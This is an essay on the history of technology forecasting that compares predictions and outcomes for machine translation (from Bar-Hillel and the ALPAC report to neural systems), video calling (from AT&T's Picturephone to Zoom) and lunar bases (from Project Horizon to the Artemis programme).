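Grammar doesn't help, because both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence. Nearby words don't settle it either. Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum started the field, had suggested that a machine could find a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already understands those words. A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right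 and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

The reader uses knowledge of the world, namely that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Macklovitch (1995) points out that the reader also has to reason with this knowledge, since a thing must be smaller than whatever it is inside. Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why one couldn't give a machine the knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia wouldn't be enough, because people know endlessly many facts that they have never stored. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

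Bar-Hillel admitted that sentences like this might be rare in scientific papers. But if they occur at all, a human has to check the whole text.

Bar-Hillel also explained why his colleagues felt so close to success. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 81 versions remain, and the problem looks nearly solved. He called this an example of the "80% fallacy". Researchers had solved many problems quickly, but those were the easy ones. The last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and some of it might never be finished.

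Most of this argument has held up. Translation does need knowledge of the world, and hand-written rules never supplied enough of it. The weak step is inferring that no imaginable program could have this knowledge because nobody knew how to give it to a machine. Bar-Hillel had already described a way around the problem in *Machine Translation* (1953), where he wrote that full automation would take trillions of bits of storage, programs that learn, or some combination of the two. In his 1960 survey he again doubted that any machine would consistently produce high-quality translations unless it could learn. Yet in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), he called speculation about learning machines "premature" at best and predicted that machine translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified translators. He was right that such speculation was premature in 1962, but that didn't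 justify a prediction about all future machine translation.

### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the US agencies funding machine translation research asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) the following April, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine without human editing, and that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

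ALPAC had good evidence. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed human editors to produce useful translations, which made them slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. In a test on physics texts, readers of unedited machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, against $33 from outside translators, and took an average of 109 days to deliver. The committee also printed recent output from four systems and noted that the sentences from 1954 were more readable. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) considers this comparison unfair because the 1954 program handled only sentences prepared for it, while the later systems had to translate unprepared text.

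The committee found no shortage of translators, either. The US Employment Service in Washington listed about 500 who wanted work and had no requests for a full-time translator.

The report's forecast was more modest than its reputation suggests. The committee thought it very unlikely that machine translation would arrive suddenly, but said nobody could rule it out. It also quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible "some day", though how soon was "anybody's guess". But the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in it was almost shameful.

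The report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. But Hutchins thinks people exaggerate its effect, since the projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had stopped before it appeared and Georgetown had received no money since 1963. A few other projects continued, including one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975. He also puts actual spending on machine translation in the decade before the report at $12–13 million, below the committee's figure of $20 million for translation and related work.

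The method that eventually worked needed fast computers and large amounts of digital text. Neither was available in 1966, so the delay would probably have been long even without this loss of funding.

### From rules to examples

The new method came from IBM researchers who were working on speech recognition. They needed text to learn which English words tend to follow which. *Oh, yes, everything's right on schedule, Fred* (Brown and Mercer, 2013) describes how hard it was to find any. The group wanted ordinary sentences that used only a thousand different words. IBM's manuals used too many, and so did children's books, of which typists had copied out about a million words. The group settled for a million and a half words of laser patents.

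In the 1980s their colleague John Cocke got talking to a stranger on a plane, who told him that the Canadian parliament kept its proceedings in computer-readable French and English. The researchers tried using these records for translation while their boss, Fred Jelinek, was on holiday. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, extracted about three million pairs of matching sentences. To translate a French sentence T, their program looked for the English sentence S with the highest value of:

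Pr(S) × Pr(T | S)

The first factor is the probability of S as a piece of English. The second is the probability that a translator given S would produce T. The program estimated both from the records, with no grammar rules or dictionary. It learned, for example, that "hear" often corresponds to "bravo", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

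Weaver suggested statistical methods for translation in 1949, and Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey warned against overestimating them. In 1988 an anonymous reviewer of the first paper by Brown and colleagues at IBM wrote that everyone had recognised the approach as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science" (quoted in the 2010 blog post *crude force of computers is not science*). The group thought the real obstacles had been weak computers and a lack of text. By 1990, computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950.

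At first, statistical translation was worse than the older rule-based method. Brown (1988) contained no examples of translated French. In *Developments in MT Research in the US*, Wilks (1993) judged that the statistical system had done better than many sceptics expected but had not equalled the quality of Systran, a commercial program built on hand-written rules.

Rule-based translation systems improved when linguists added rules, but each new rule could interfere with existing ones. Statistical systems improved with more text and computing power, which the internet and the chip industry were supplying for other purposes. Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016. These networks represent words as lists of numbers and produce each word of a translation using the whole source sentence and the words already written. They could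 therefore learn from distant context, which earlier statistical systems mostly missed because they worked with short phrases.

In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and tested it on translation. Their larger version had about 213 million adjustable numbers, or less than seven billion bits at 32 bits each. By learning, it translated well with far less storage than the trillions of bits Bar-Hillel estimated in 1953. The largest language models do hold trillions of bits. They easily handle his example of the box in the pen and come close to the universal encyclopedia he thought impossible.

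A forecaster in 1966 who extended the progress of rule-based systems would have predicted very slow improvement, and for those systems this was about right. The forecaster could have found in Weaver's memorandum and Bar-Hillel's remarks on learning what kind of method might do better, but not when it would. That would have required predicting when computers would be fast enough and when millions of translated sentences would exist in digital form. Few linguists had any reason to ask these questions, since neither was about linguistics.

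### Five arrival dates

Machine translation has no single arrival date, so the error in a forecast depends on the standard:

| Standard | Date | Years after 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists can get the gist of a Russian paper | About 1963 | 9 |
| Free translation on the web | 1997 | 43 |
| Live speech translation in an internet calling program | 2014–15 | 60–61 |
| Parity with professional translators on a test set | 2018 | 64 |
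| Live translation of ordinary phone calls | 2024–25 | 70–71 |

The first date is when Georgetown's system was running at the Euratom laboratories in Italy. The date could arguably be earlier, because by 1952 researchers working through a program's steps by hand had produced output that an expert could follow. The second date is when the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish, a service that used Systran's software.

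In March 2018, Microsoft said its system had matched human translators at translating Chinese news into English. Its judges had scored sentences one at a time. Later that year, other researchers showed whole documents to professional translators, who preferred the human versions. Sentences that are fine individually can still be inconsistent about what a pronoun refers to or use two names for the same thing.

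Language models have since improved on this, partly because they can work with much longer passages. The Conference on Machine Translation compares systems every year, and in 2025 its organisers chose harder texts because the usual ones had become too easy. Live translation has also spread from phones to headphones, including Apple's AirPods in 2025.

The remaining gaps are mostly where examples are scarce or mistakes have serious consequences. Google's free service covered about 250 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages by 2025, and many of the others have little written text to learn from. For literature, Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger compared published translations with the output of nine systems and reported in 2025 that the human versions were consistently better, while the language models translated too literally. The models they tested dated from 2024 or earlier, so the gap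 may well be smaller now. According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, Bar-Hillel gave up all hope in the early 1950s of an acceptable machine translation of real literature. A translation can be acceptable without being as good as the published one, and by that lower standard he was probably wrong here too.

In legal and medical text, a rare mistake can matter more than average quality. Bar-Hillel warned in his 1960 survey that smooth, grammatical output would be dangerous because readers would have few clues that something was wrong. Neural systems made this problem worse, since their mistakes are usually fluent. In 2024 US health regulators began requiring a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical documents. Bar-Hillel had recommended the same combination of machine translation and human editing, though the machine now does far more of the work.

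### Wrong about the machine or wrong about its users

| Forecast | About | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: translation in important fields of several languages by 1957–59 | Capability | Decades too early, unless rough output counts |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: commercial centres pairing machines with editors had a serious chance of becoming a reality soon | Adoption | Too early, as he accepted by 1962 |
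| Bar-Hillel, 1962: machines will never approach qualified translators | Capability | Wrong by 2018 at the latest for news |
| ALPAC, 1966: no useful machine translation in immediate prospect | Capability | Right |
| ALPAC, 1966: no pressing need for it | Adoption | Right for US agencies reading Russian, wrong for the public |

RAND's 1964 forecast of automated translators is too loosely worded to fit either category.

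Dostert and Bar-Hillel both treated rules as the only way a machine could translate. Dostert saw six rules work and assumed that about a hundred would handle the rest. Bar-Hillel concluded that machines could not translate because he saw that no number of rules would be enough. Together their errors resemble Amara's law, although different people made them. Speech researchers made much the same mistake in 2003 when they expected their own methods to last for decades.

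ALPAC's mistake about demand was unrelated to method, because machine translation became popular before statistical and neural systems made it good. When Babel Fish opened to the public in 1997, it used Systran's software, which still relied on hand-written rules. Systran's first developer, Peter Toma, had worked on the Georgetown project. Church (1991) listed several commercial systems on sale for under $100,000, a price that suited large organisations. Six years later, anyone with a web browser could use one for free.

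A calculation that Bar-Hillel made in 1962 helps to explain why. He supposed that a human takes two hours to translate a page, which a scientist then reads in six minutes, while the machine's version takes twelve minutes to read. With a hundred readers, the machine saves two hours of translating and wastes ten hours of reading. But the same figures give a break-even point:

120 minutes saved ÷ 6 extra minutes per reader = 20 readers

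Based on costs, ALPAC also arrived at a threshold of about twenty readers, above which human translation was the better choice. Both Bar-Hillel and the committee had in mind scientific papers with many readers. On the web, one person often wants to read a page once and would never have paid a translator for it. A poor translation was worth having for that reader as soon as it was free and immediate. The committee had looked for demand among people who already ordered translations, but most eventual users had never ordered one.

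## Video calling: working in 1964, common in 2020

Engineers had a usable picture for video calling by the 1960s, but few people made video calls for another forty years. Free web translation, by contrast, found millions of users while it was still poor.

Lindbergh, in *The Past, Present, and Future of Video Telephony*, traces confident predictions that video would replace voice calls back to at least 1927. In the mid-1930s the German post office ran a public video service in four cities. In the summer of 1964 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, opened Picturephone booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. Scientific American's *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket* (1964) quotes the company's description of it as the first visual telephone system with dialling and "an acceptable picture". The capability date is 1964 by that standard, or the mid-1930s if a rougher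 picture counts.

### AT&T's forecasts and its customers

A three-minute call from a booth cost between $16 and $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, and few people paid for one. In 1970 AT&T began leasing an improved Picturephone for offices and homes, first in Pittsburgh and a year later in Chicago. *The Videophone* (Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, 1992), a technology assessment by Washington University students, gives the price as $160 a month, which is more than $1,300 in today's money.

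Company officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology. Digital Trends instead gives the 1975 forecast as 50,000 sets in 25 cities, and the mid-1980s forecast is also reported as two million. Early sales were far below all of these forecasts. Utley's *The Perils Of Market Research* quotes a March 1972 speech by Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, in which he gave the figures after a year and a half. Pittsburgh had eight paying customers with 30 sets, and Chicago had 46 customers with 166 sets after a vigorous sales campaign and a 50% discount.

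That brought the total to about 200 sets in the two cities, three years before the forecast date for 100,000. AT&T conceded that the service would probably not be widely used in homes until the 1990s. In 1973 it stopped trying to sell the service nationally, having spent an estimated $500 million.

Molnar had made a much longer-range forecast in 1969, when he introduced Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of the laboratory's magazine. He predicted that before 2000 the Picturephone would replace existing means of communication, as the telephone had replaced letters and telegrams, and that it would make many trips unnecessary, so cities could be less dense and have less traffic.

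Molnar's evidence came from people who already had someone to call by Picturephone. Staff at Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters used it daily and liked it. So did employees of Westinghouse, an electrical company that was testing 41 sets in its Pittsburgh and New York offices. Their experience couldn't show whether people outside these companies would pay $160 a month for the service. Molnar noticed that new users worried about how they would look on the screen, but he expected this to fade as the novelty wore off.

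### Meetings instead of flights

Companies still promoted group video meetings as a replacement for business trips in the 1970s and 1980s, even after the Picturephone had failed. IBM, the insurer Aetna and the satellite company Comsat set up Satellite Business Systems in 1975 to put video rooms in customers' offices and link them by satellite. The venture dropped the video service after a few disappointing years. AT&T offered public video rooms in twelve cities, but customers had to book ahead and travel across town to reach one.

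Analysts estimated demand by using travel records to count the long-distance trips a firm's employees made to meetings, then calculating how much money video would save. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, points out that such estimates assumed the same people would hold the same meeting, at the same time and for the same length, whether in person or by video. But much of the value of video came from meetings that would otherwise have taken place late, without a key person or not at all.

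A trial in Phoenix, Arizona, had shown this in the 1970s. AT&T and the US government installed Picturephones in the courts, the jail and the offices of probation officers and public defenders. The lawyers visited their jailed clients as often as before and also talked to them by video, so total communication rose. Boeing had a similar experience in the 1980s while developing the 757 airliner. Its twelve video rooms around Seattle were 3 to 38 miles apart, too close to save any flights, but they sped up the work.

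In *Videoconferencing as a Technology to Support Group Work* (1988), Carmen Egido reviewed the whole record and gave two main reasons for the failure: companies had used poor methods to find out what users needed, and they had presented video as a direct replacement for meeting in person. Better cameras would not have corrected either mistake, because both were about people and offices.

Molnar's forecast is hard to score exactly because he named a date but no share of trips. A forecast about commuting is easier to score. Ackerman and colleagues quote a 1989 book in which some observers projected that as much as 20% of the US population could be doing computerised work at home by the turn of the century. The 2000 census counted 4.2 million people who worked mainly at home, or 1.5% of the population. That count left out occasional home workers, but there could not have been enough of them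 to bring the total to 20%.

### The cost of bandwidth

A Picturephone needed three pairs of wires to the local exchange, where a telephone needed one, and equipment about every mile to correct the picture signal. For distances over six miles, the system converted the picture and sound into 6.3 million bits per second. On one of Bell's long-distance cables, two of these signals took the place of a block of 600 telephone calls:

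600 ÷ 2 = 300 telephone calls displaced by each video call

AT&T therefore had to charge high prices or lose money. It also didn't offer long-distance Picturephone service at first, so customers in Pittsburgh could make video calls only to other people in Pittsburgh, whom they could visit fairly easily.

Better compression, which removes detail the eye hardly misses, slowly solved this problem. In 1992 AT&T introduced the $1,499 VideoPhone 2500, which sent colour video over an ordinary telephone line at 19,200 bits per second, about 1/330 of the Picturephone's rate. Equipping a company's meeting room for video cost close to $1 million in the early 1980s but could cost under $10,000 by the mid-1990s.

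The VideoPhone failed too. Its failure is some evidence that cost was not the whole explanation, but the evidence is not strong because the picture was bad. The screen measured 3.3 inches diagonally and showed at most ten frames a second, or two at its sharpest setting. Nobody could offer a good picture at a low price until fast internet connections were common.

### The network effect

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each owner as more people own one. Suppose a household makes 200 telephone calls a month, and one in every 1,000 of the people it calls has a video phone. On average it can make:

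200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 video calls a month

Suppose a household pays $160 a month for a video phone and makes 200 calls a month. If one in 1,000 of the people it calls has a video phone, it averages one video call every five months, at $800 per call. If half of them have one, it can make 100 video calls a month at $1.60 each. A first buyer with 100 contacts has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of being unable to video call any of them.

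Large companies could partly avoid this problem by buying sets for all their managers at once, so Bell Labs expected them to be the first customers. But competing manufacturers of meeting-room equipment made incompatible systems until about 1990, so a firm that could make video calls internally often couldn't call another firm.

The network effect also distorts forecasts. Elton cites an argument that joining a network early can be rational if one expects enough others to follow. A seller therefore has to convince customers that the product will succeed, and an optimistic forecast is one way to do so. Gordon and Helmer had shown that experts can find a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. A video phone may have two such forecasts, success and failure, because whether people buy it depends on whether they expect it to succeed.

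Office politics pushes forecasts the same way. Elton doubted that a manager asking for money to launch a service would put its chance of success at 40%, even if the possible profit justified the risk. He therefore expected most new services to fail at first and most forecasts to predict that they would succeed. Published forecasts also tended to show demand as a single curve. If a service is equally likely to attract a million customers or almost none, the average is about 500,000, which is far from either likely outcome.

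### Weak demand for being seen

Many people did not want to be on camera. Ackerman and colleagues report that users in AT&T's tests let a videophone ring eleven times on average before answering, while they fixed their hair and clothes and straightened their desks. Callers could switch off the picture, but then the other person might wonder why.

Michael Noll, who had worked on marketing at AT&T, argued in *Anatomy of a failure* that the Picturephone failed mainly because seeing the other person added little to a telephone call, and may have made it worse for some users. He concluded that technology and cost had little to do with the failure. Kraut and Fish (1995), in *Prospects for video telephony*, replied that Noll had overstated the case. They pointed to trials in which people kept using video phones, and expected people at home to use them mostly for routine social calls.

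Kraut and Fish were right about the home. Noll's explanation fits the 1970s, when the value of adding a picture had to justify $160 a month, but a small benefit is enough when the call is free. The benefit also depends on who is calling whom. Lawyers in Phoenix used the Picturephone heavily for extra conversations with clients in jail, whereas an executive in Pittsburgh could use an ordinary telephone instead.

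### Telephones, faxes and e-mail

Conference calls met much of the demand that forecasters had expected video to meet. They worked from any telephone and needed no special room. Laboratory experiments found that seeing the other people added much less to business meetings than the industry had assumed, but companies had already committed large sums to video by then. According to Elton, audio conferencing earned $380 million in the US in 1989 and two-way corporate video earned $203 million, even though video cost far more per meeting.

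The videophone's other rivals were harder to foresee. In 1992 Ackerman and colleagues sent questions to mailing lists for computing and telecommunications specialists and got fifteen replies. The median forecast was that 20% of American businesses and 1% of households would own videophones by 2002, but answers to both questions ranged from 0 to 70%. One respondent, a member of AT&T's technical staff, answered 0% to both and called the videophone "a dead end", arguing that pagers, mobile telephones, fax machines and computer bulletin boards let people do business in new ways and the videophone did not.

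### Equipment that people already owned

Video calling spread because people bought the equipment for other reasons. About 3% of American adults had broadband at home in 2000, and about two thirds had it in 2010. They bought it for faster web pages, music and films, and paid a flat monthly price, so a video call cost nothing extra. Skype, a free program for calls over the internet, added video in early 2006, when laptop makers were starting to build in cameras. Apple added a front camera and its FaceTime program to the iPhone in 2010, and WhatsApp introduced video calls in 2016.

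This removed the bandwidth cost and most of the network effect. A new user's friends no longer had to spend $1,499 each, because they already had suitable phones and at most needed to install a program. Some of the network effect remained because people could not call between Skype, FaceTime and WhatsApp.

A camera and a fast connection were still not enough to make people use video. Helmer had called portable video telephones "virtually certain" by 2000, and mobile phones with video calling went on sale in Japan at about that time, but most owners ignored the feature. In 2010 the Pew Research Center found that 19% of American adults had ever tried a video call. Families with distant relatives adopted it during the next decade, while most office workers still held conference calls by voice.

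### The jump in 2020

In March 2020 governments closed offices and schools to slow the spread of COVID-19. Video calls had previously competed with meeting in person, but for many people they were now the only way to see anyone. The video-meeting company Zoom had at most 10 million participants a day in December 2019 and more than 300 million in April 2020, counting people once for each meeting they joined. By April 2021, according to Pew, 81% of American adults had used video calls since the pandemic began.

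Much of this use lasted. Zoom's revenue rose from about $620 million in the year to January 2020 to $4.67 billion in the year to January 2025, and did not fall in any year between. Skype did not share in the growth, and Microsoft closed it in May 2025 in favour of Teams, its program for office meetings and messages. Discomfort with the camera also persisted. In Pew's 2021 survey, 40% of people who had made video calls said the calls often or sometimes wore them out.

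Video calling has had a large effect on office work. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked about 7% of paid days at home in 2019, about 60% in May 2020 and a little over a quarter in 2025. Video calls are only part of the cause, because working at home also requires shared files, messaging and employers who allow it.

Business travel recovered more than Molnar would have expected. The Global Business Travel Association puts worldwide spending at $1.43 trillion in 2019 and about $1.47 trillion in 2024. US consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over those years, so real spending was still perhaps 15% lower. Video probably replaced some trips for good. But the number of video meetings grew many times over while travel fell only modestly, which supports Elton's view that most video meetings do not replace a trip.

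### How far off the dates were

| Forecast | Forecast horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, about 1970: 50,000 to 100,000 in use by 1975 | 5 years | A few hundred at most, and withdrawn from sale in 1973 |
| AT&T, about 1970: a million by 1980 | 10 years | Around 2000, if computers with webcams count |
| Molnar, 1969: many trips unnecessary before 2000 | 31 years | About 2020 |
| Japanese panel, 1992: meetings by video telephone in 2003 | 11 years | Possible by then, common in 2020 |
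| Fifteen specialists, 1992: in 1% of households by 2002 | 10 years | Probably about right for purpose-built videophones |
| Larry Roberts, 1992: not appreciable until 2005 | 13 years | About right |

AT&T's forecast of a million users and Molnar's forecast about travel were each about twenty years too early. As a share of the forecast horizon, the error was much larger for the shorter-range forecast, at 200% compared with about 65%. However, both forecasts came from the same company, and the events they predicted were not equally demanding.

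Roberts, one of the creators of the network that became the internet, did best. Elon University's record of his forecast comes from another computer scientist, Gordon Bell, who recalled it in 1995. The forecast covered videoconferencing and video on demand. YouTube opened to the public in 2005, and Skype added video a few months later. Roberts and the fifteen specialists had an advantage over AT&T because they knew that the Picturephone had failed. That knowledge didn't prevent a 1996 book from predicting that videoconferencing would be mainstream by the end of the decade. In *Distance Multimedia* (2008), a co-author of the 1996 book wrote "How wrong!" about this prediction.

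Communications forecasts as a whole did better than this. In Ono and Wedemeyer's *Assessing the Validity of the Delphi Technique* (1994), 25 experts checked a sixteen-year-old Delphi survey about communications in Hawaii. About half of the events they could evaluate had turned out as forecast.

The 1996 book's author later wrote that he and his colleague had been too optimistic in the short term and perhaps not optimistic enough in the longer term. This matches Amara's law, but Molnar's date was too early even at a range of 31 years, so the law fits the speed of the final rise better than it fits the dates. AT&T expected use to grow tenfold between 1975 and 1980, while the number of people in Zoom meetings grew thirtyfold in four months, without anyone having to manufacture 300 million telephones first.

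Sceptics missed this rise too. *Invention & Technology* joked after 2000 that the Picturephone was the technology of the future and always would be. Wymbs and Schnaars (2004) concluded in *On the persistence of lackluster demand* that growth often takes longer than expected and reaches a lower level, which fit the previous forty years well but was a poor guide to the next twenty. Video calls between relatives would probably have become common without the pandemic, since they were already spreading through phones. It is much less clear when offices would have adopted them, because companies had owned the necessary equipment for years and mostly left it unused.

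## Lunar bases: a date that depends on a decision to pay

Unlike video calling, which needed millions of customers, a permanent lunar base needs only one. That customer has to be willing to spend many billions of dollars over many years, and so far only governments have considered doing so. The RAND space panel's date of 1984 was not unusually hopeful compared with American plans, which since 1959 have repeatedly put a base between seven and eighteen years away.

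### Plans from 1959 to 2026

In June 1959 the US Army completed Project Horizon, a study of a military outpost on the Moon. The Army's *Summary and Supporting Considerations* (1959) scheduled the first cargo landing for January 1965 and the first two men for that April. Twelve men would occupy the finished outpost in November 1966, living in buried metal tanks with nuclear reactors for power. The Army estimated the cost at $6 billion over eight and a half years. The plan required 149 Saturn rocket launches by November 1966, though no Saturn had yet flown. Saturns of all types eventually flew 32 times, the last in 1975.

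Air Force contractors were working on rival plans. The Space Review's *Nuking the site from orbit* describes them using the notes of Edwin Hartman, a NASA official who attended the briefings in March 1959. Boeing expected a base to be operating by the end of the 1960s and 116 men to have reached the Moon by 1973. North American Aviation expected the first landing in 1963 or 1964. Hartman thought the presentations "all seemed a little fantastic" and that the companies had stretched very little knowledge too far.

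In October 1961, H. H. Koelle, who had led the team behind Project Horizon and by then worked for NASA, gave new dates at a conference. According to an Associated Press report reproduced in *Wednesday, October 11, 1961*, he expected a permanent station on the Moon in 1970, and a settlement and about 500 round trips a year by 1975. The date for a permanent station had slipped by more than three years in 28 months. As of late 2026, 28 people have flown to the Moon, 24 of them during Apollo.

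Later plans came from presidents or the people advising them:

| Plan | Year | Base expected | Years ahead | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Horizon | 1959 | 1966 | 7 | Never approved |
| Koelle's timetable | 1961 | 1970 | 9 | Never approved |
| Space Task Group, advising President Nixon | 1969 | 1978–83 | 9–14 | Nixon chose the space shuttle instead |
| Space Exploration Initiative, under the first President Bush | 1989 | Early 2000s | More than 10 | Congress refused to pay |
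| Constellation, under the second President Bush | 2006 | 2024 | 18 | President Obama cancelled it in 2010 |
| NASA's Moon Base, part of the Artemis programme | 2026 | 2036 | 10 | Under way |

From the first plan to the last, the slippage rate is:

(2036 − 1966) ÷ (2026 − 1959) = 70 ÷ 67 ≈ 1.04

In 1959 a lunar base was forecast to be seven years away, and it is now forecast to be ten years away. Most of these dates came from people who wanted money for a base, so they may have been more optimistic than independent experts' forecasts would have been. But the RAND panel's date was also far too early.

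### A budget for the landing and none for the base

The Moon landing shows how good the engineers' dates were once somebody paid. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to fund a landing before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. That was a little over four years after the Army's date of April 1965. The delay has two parts. Kennedy's decision came two years after Project Horizon, and the work then took just over eight years, where the Army had allowed just under six:

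2.0 years waiting for a decision + 2.3 years of extra work = 4.3 years late

The work therefore took about 40% longer than the Army expected. Apollo used a different design, so the comparison is rough, but the estimate was respectable for one made before anyone had flown in space. The base was due in November 1966 and is now sixty years late. Nobody can divide that delay in the same way, because no one has started building a base.

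NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, then fell to about 1% in 1975 and less than 0.5% in recent years. At the 1966 share, it would now receive roughly $300 billion a year instead of about $25 billion. In 1968, also before the landing, NASA decided to build no more than the fifteen Saturn V rockets it had already ordered, although no other American rocket could send people to the Moon.

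Kennedy's goal had a deadline and a rival, the Soviet Union. Once Apollo 11 had met that goal, the main reason for the spending was gone, and nobody had found a use for a base that justified the cost. The Air Force's contractors, asked what they could do from the Moon, had concluded that many of the jobs were easier to do from Earth orbit. The Space Review's *Boeing’s early lunar base concept of 1959* reports that Boeing estimated a satellite would be five to ten times cheaper for scientific observations. A satellite could also do most of what a military base on the Moon would have done, much as the telephone could do most of what a videophone did.

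A lack of money also ended the later plans. In 1989 NASA estimated that its plans for the Moon and Mars would together cost about $500 billion over two or three decades, and Congress provided almost none of it. Twenty years later, a review led by the retired aerospace executive Norman Augustine found that Constellation needed about $3 billion a year more than it was getting. Without that money, work on a lander and equipment for the lunar surface would have to wait until well into the 2030s, if it happened at all.

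### Conditional and unconditional dates

The Army wrote that its schedule required an early decision and "adequate funding". The schedule was therefore a conditional forecast, which gives a date for an event only if something else happens first. Since nobody decided to build the outpost, the forecast was never really tested. An unconditional forecast, such as the RAND panel's, also has to account for the chance that nobody will pay for the project.

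A date that depends on funding is more useful to a government deciding whether to pay. It is also easier to excuse if missed, because its defenders can always say that the funding was inadequate. The best protection against that excuse is to name a sum, as the Army did with its $6 billion estimate. Apollo cost about $24 billion, according to The Space Review, or four times as much. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference, and Apollo produced only short visits by twelve men, not a base. The Army's outpost would therefore almost certainly have been late even if Congress had provided the full $6 billion at once.

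To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, multiply two probabilities:

P(base by 2036) = P(funding continues) × P(base by 2036 if funding continues)

Suppose engineers are 80% sure of finishing a lunar base by 2036 if funding continues. If each year's budget has a 90% chance of continuing the programme, the chance that it survives ten budgets is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of a base by 2036 is then 0.35 × 0.8, or about 28%. An engineer who says 80% and a political analyst who says 28% may therefore agree on all the underlying probabilities, because only the analyst's figure includes the risk of losing funding.

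Uncertainty about when a decision will come also spreads out the possible dates. Suppose a base takes exactly ten years to build after a firm decision, and there is a 5% chance of such a decision in any year:

| | Decision made today | 5% chance of a decision each year |
|---|---|---|
| One chance in four of a base within | – | 16 years |
| Even chance of a base within | – | 24 years |
| Three chances in four of a base within | – | 37 years |
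| Certain date | 10 years | None |

The middle half of the possible dates spans 21 years, even though this example has no engineering uncertainty. The RAND space panel's narrow ranges make sense only for projects whose funding is settled. Each year without a decision makes the even-chance date a year later, as with the breakthrough that has the same chance of arriving every year. American plans have slipped at close to that rate since 1959. The same arithmetic applies where a government might ban a technology instead of funding it, as some politicians now propose for advanced AI.

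### The schedule at the end of 2026

In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, the first people to travel that far since 1972. A landing is planned for 2028. Wendy Whitman Cobb, a space policy scholar quoted in Scientific American's *Inside NASA’s ‘very ambitious’ moon base plan* (2026), points out that Artemis was originally supposed to land people in 2024. But NASA had been planning for 2028 until March 2019, when Vice President Mike Pence told it to land within five years. The 2024 date was political, and seven years later the schedule is back to 2028.

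In December 2025 President Trump ordered NASA to land people by 2028 and to begin a permanent outpost by 2030. NASA presented its plan for the base in March 2026. These are the main official dates, along with China's:

| Event | Date | What the date assumes |
|---|---|---|
| First launch for the base (Griffin-1, a cargo lander) | By the end of 2026 | The lander and its rocket are ready |
| Artemis III, a docking test in Earth orbit | 2027 | Three large rockets launch in quick succession, two of them carrying new test landers |
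| Artemis IV, a crewed landing | 2028 | At least one of the two landers is safe for people |
| American crews at the base every six months | 2032 | Cargo landings become routine, and funding survives the 2028 election |
| Permanent American outpost | 2036 | A nuclear reactor works on the Moon, and funding also survives the 2032 election |
| Chinese crewed landing | By 2030 | A new rocket, capsule and lander all work |
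| Basic version of the China-led research station | About 2035 | China keeps paying, and partners such as Russia contribute |

In mid-November Griffin-1 was still due to launch in late 2026, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026). NASA ordered a Griffin flight in 2020, long before this plan existed, for a landing in 2023, so calling it the first launch for the base is partly relabelling an earlier mission. The lander's developer failed in its first attempt to reach the lunar surface, in 2024.

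The Artemis III schedule is under more pressure. In September NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff that the mission was about 90 days behind schedule (FOX 35, *NASA workforce memo details Artemis III launch delays*, 2026). A month later he said it was still on track for the summer of 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *NASA says it will build a moon base and land astronauts*), but Wall noted that there was no firm launch date (*NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, 2026).

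Both landers are unproven. SpaceX's is a version of Starship. By October, Starship had only recently completed its first orbital test flight, according to CNN's *‘The most complicated launch campaign ever’* (2026). Blue Origin's lander has not flown, and in May New Glenn, the rocket meant to carry it, exploded during a ground test and destroyed the launch site. The company's chief executive first said New Glenn would fly again before the end of 2026. By November he expected a January 2027 launch, according to Engadget's *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* (2026).

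NASA (2026) has tried to make the 2028 landing less dependent on any one supplier. It is keeping both landers and two possible upper stages for its own rocket as options, and it has ordered a lighter spacesuit for the first moonwalks. These precautions are sensible, but a crewed test is still to come and only two years are left, so a delay of a year or more would be unsurprising.

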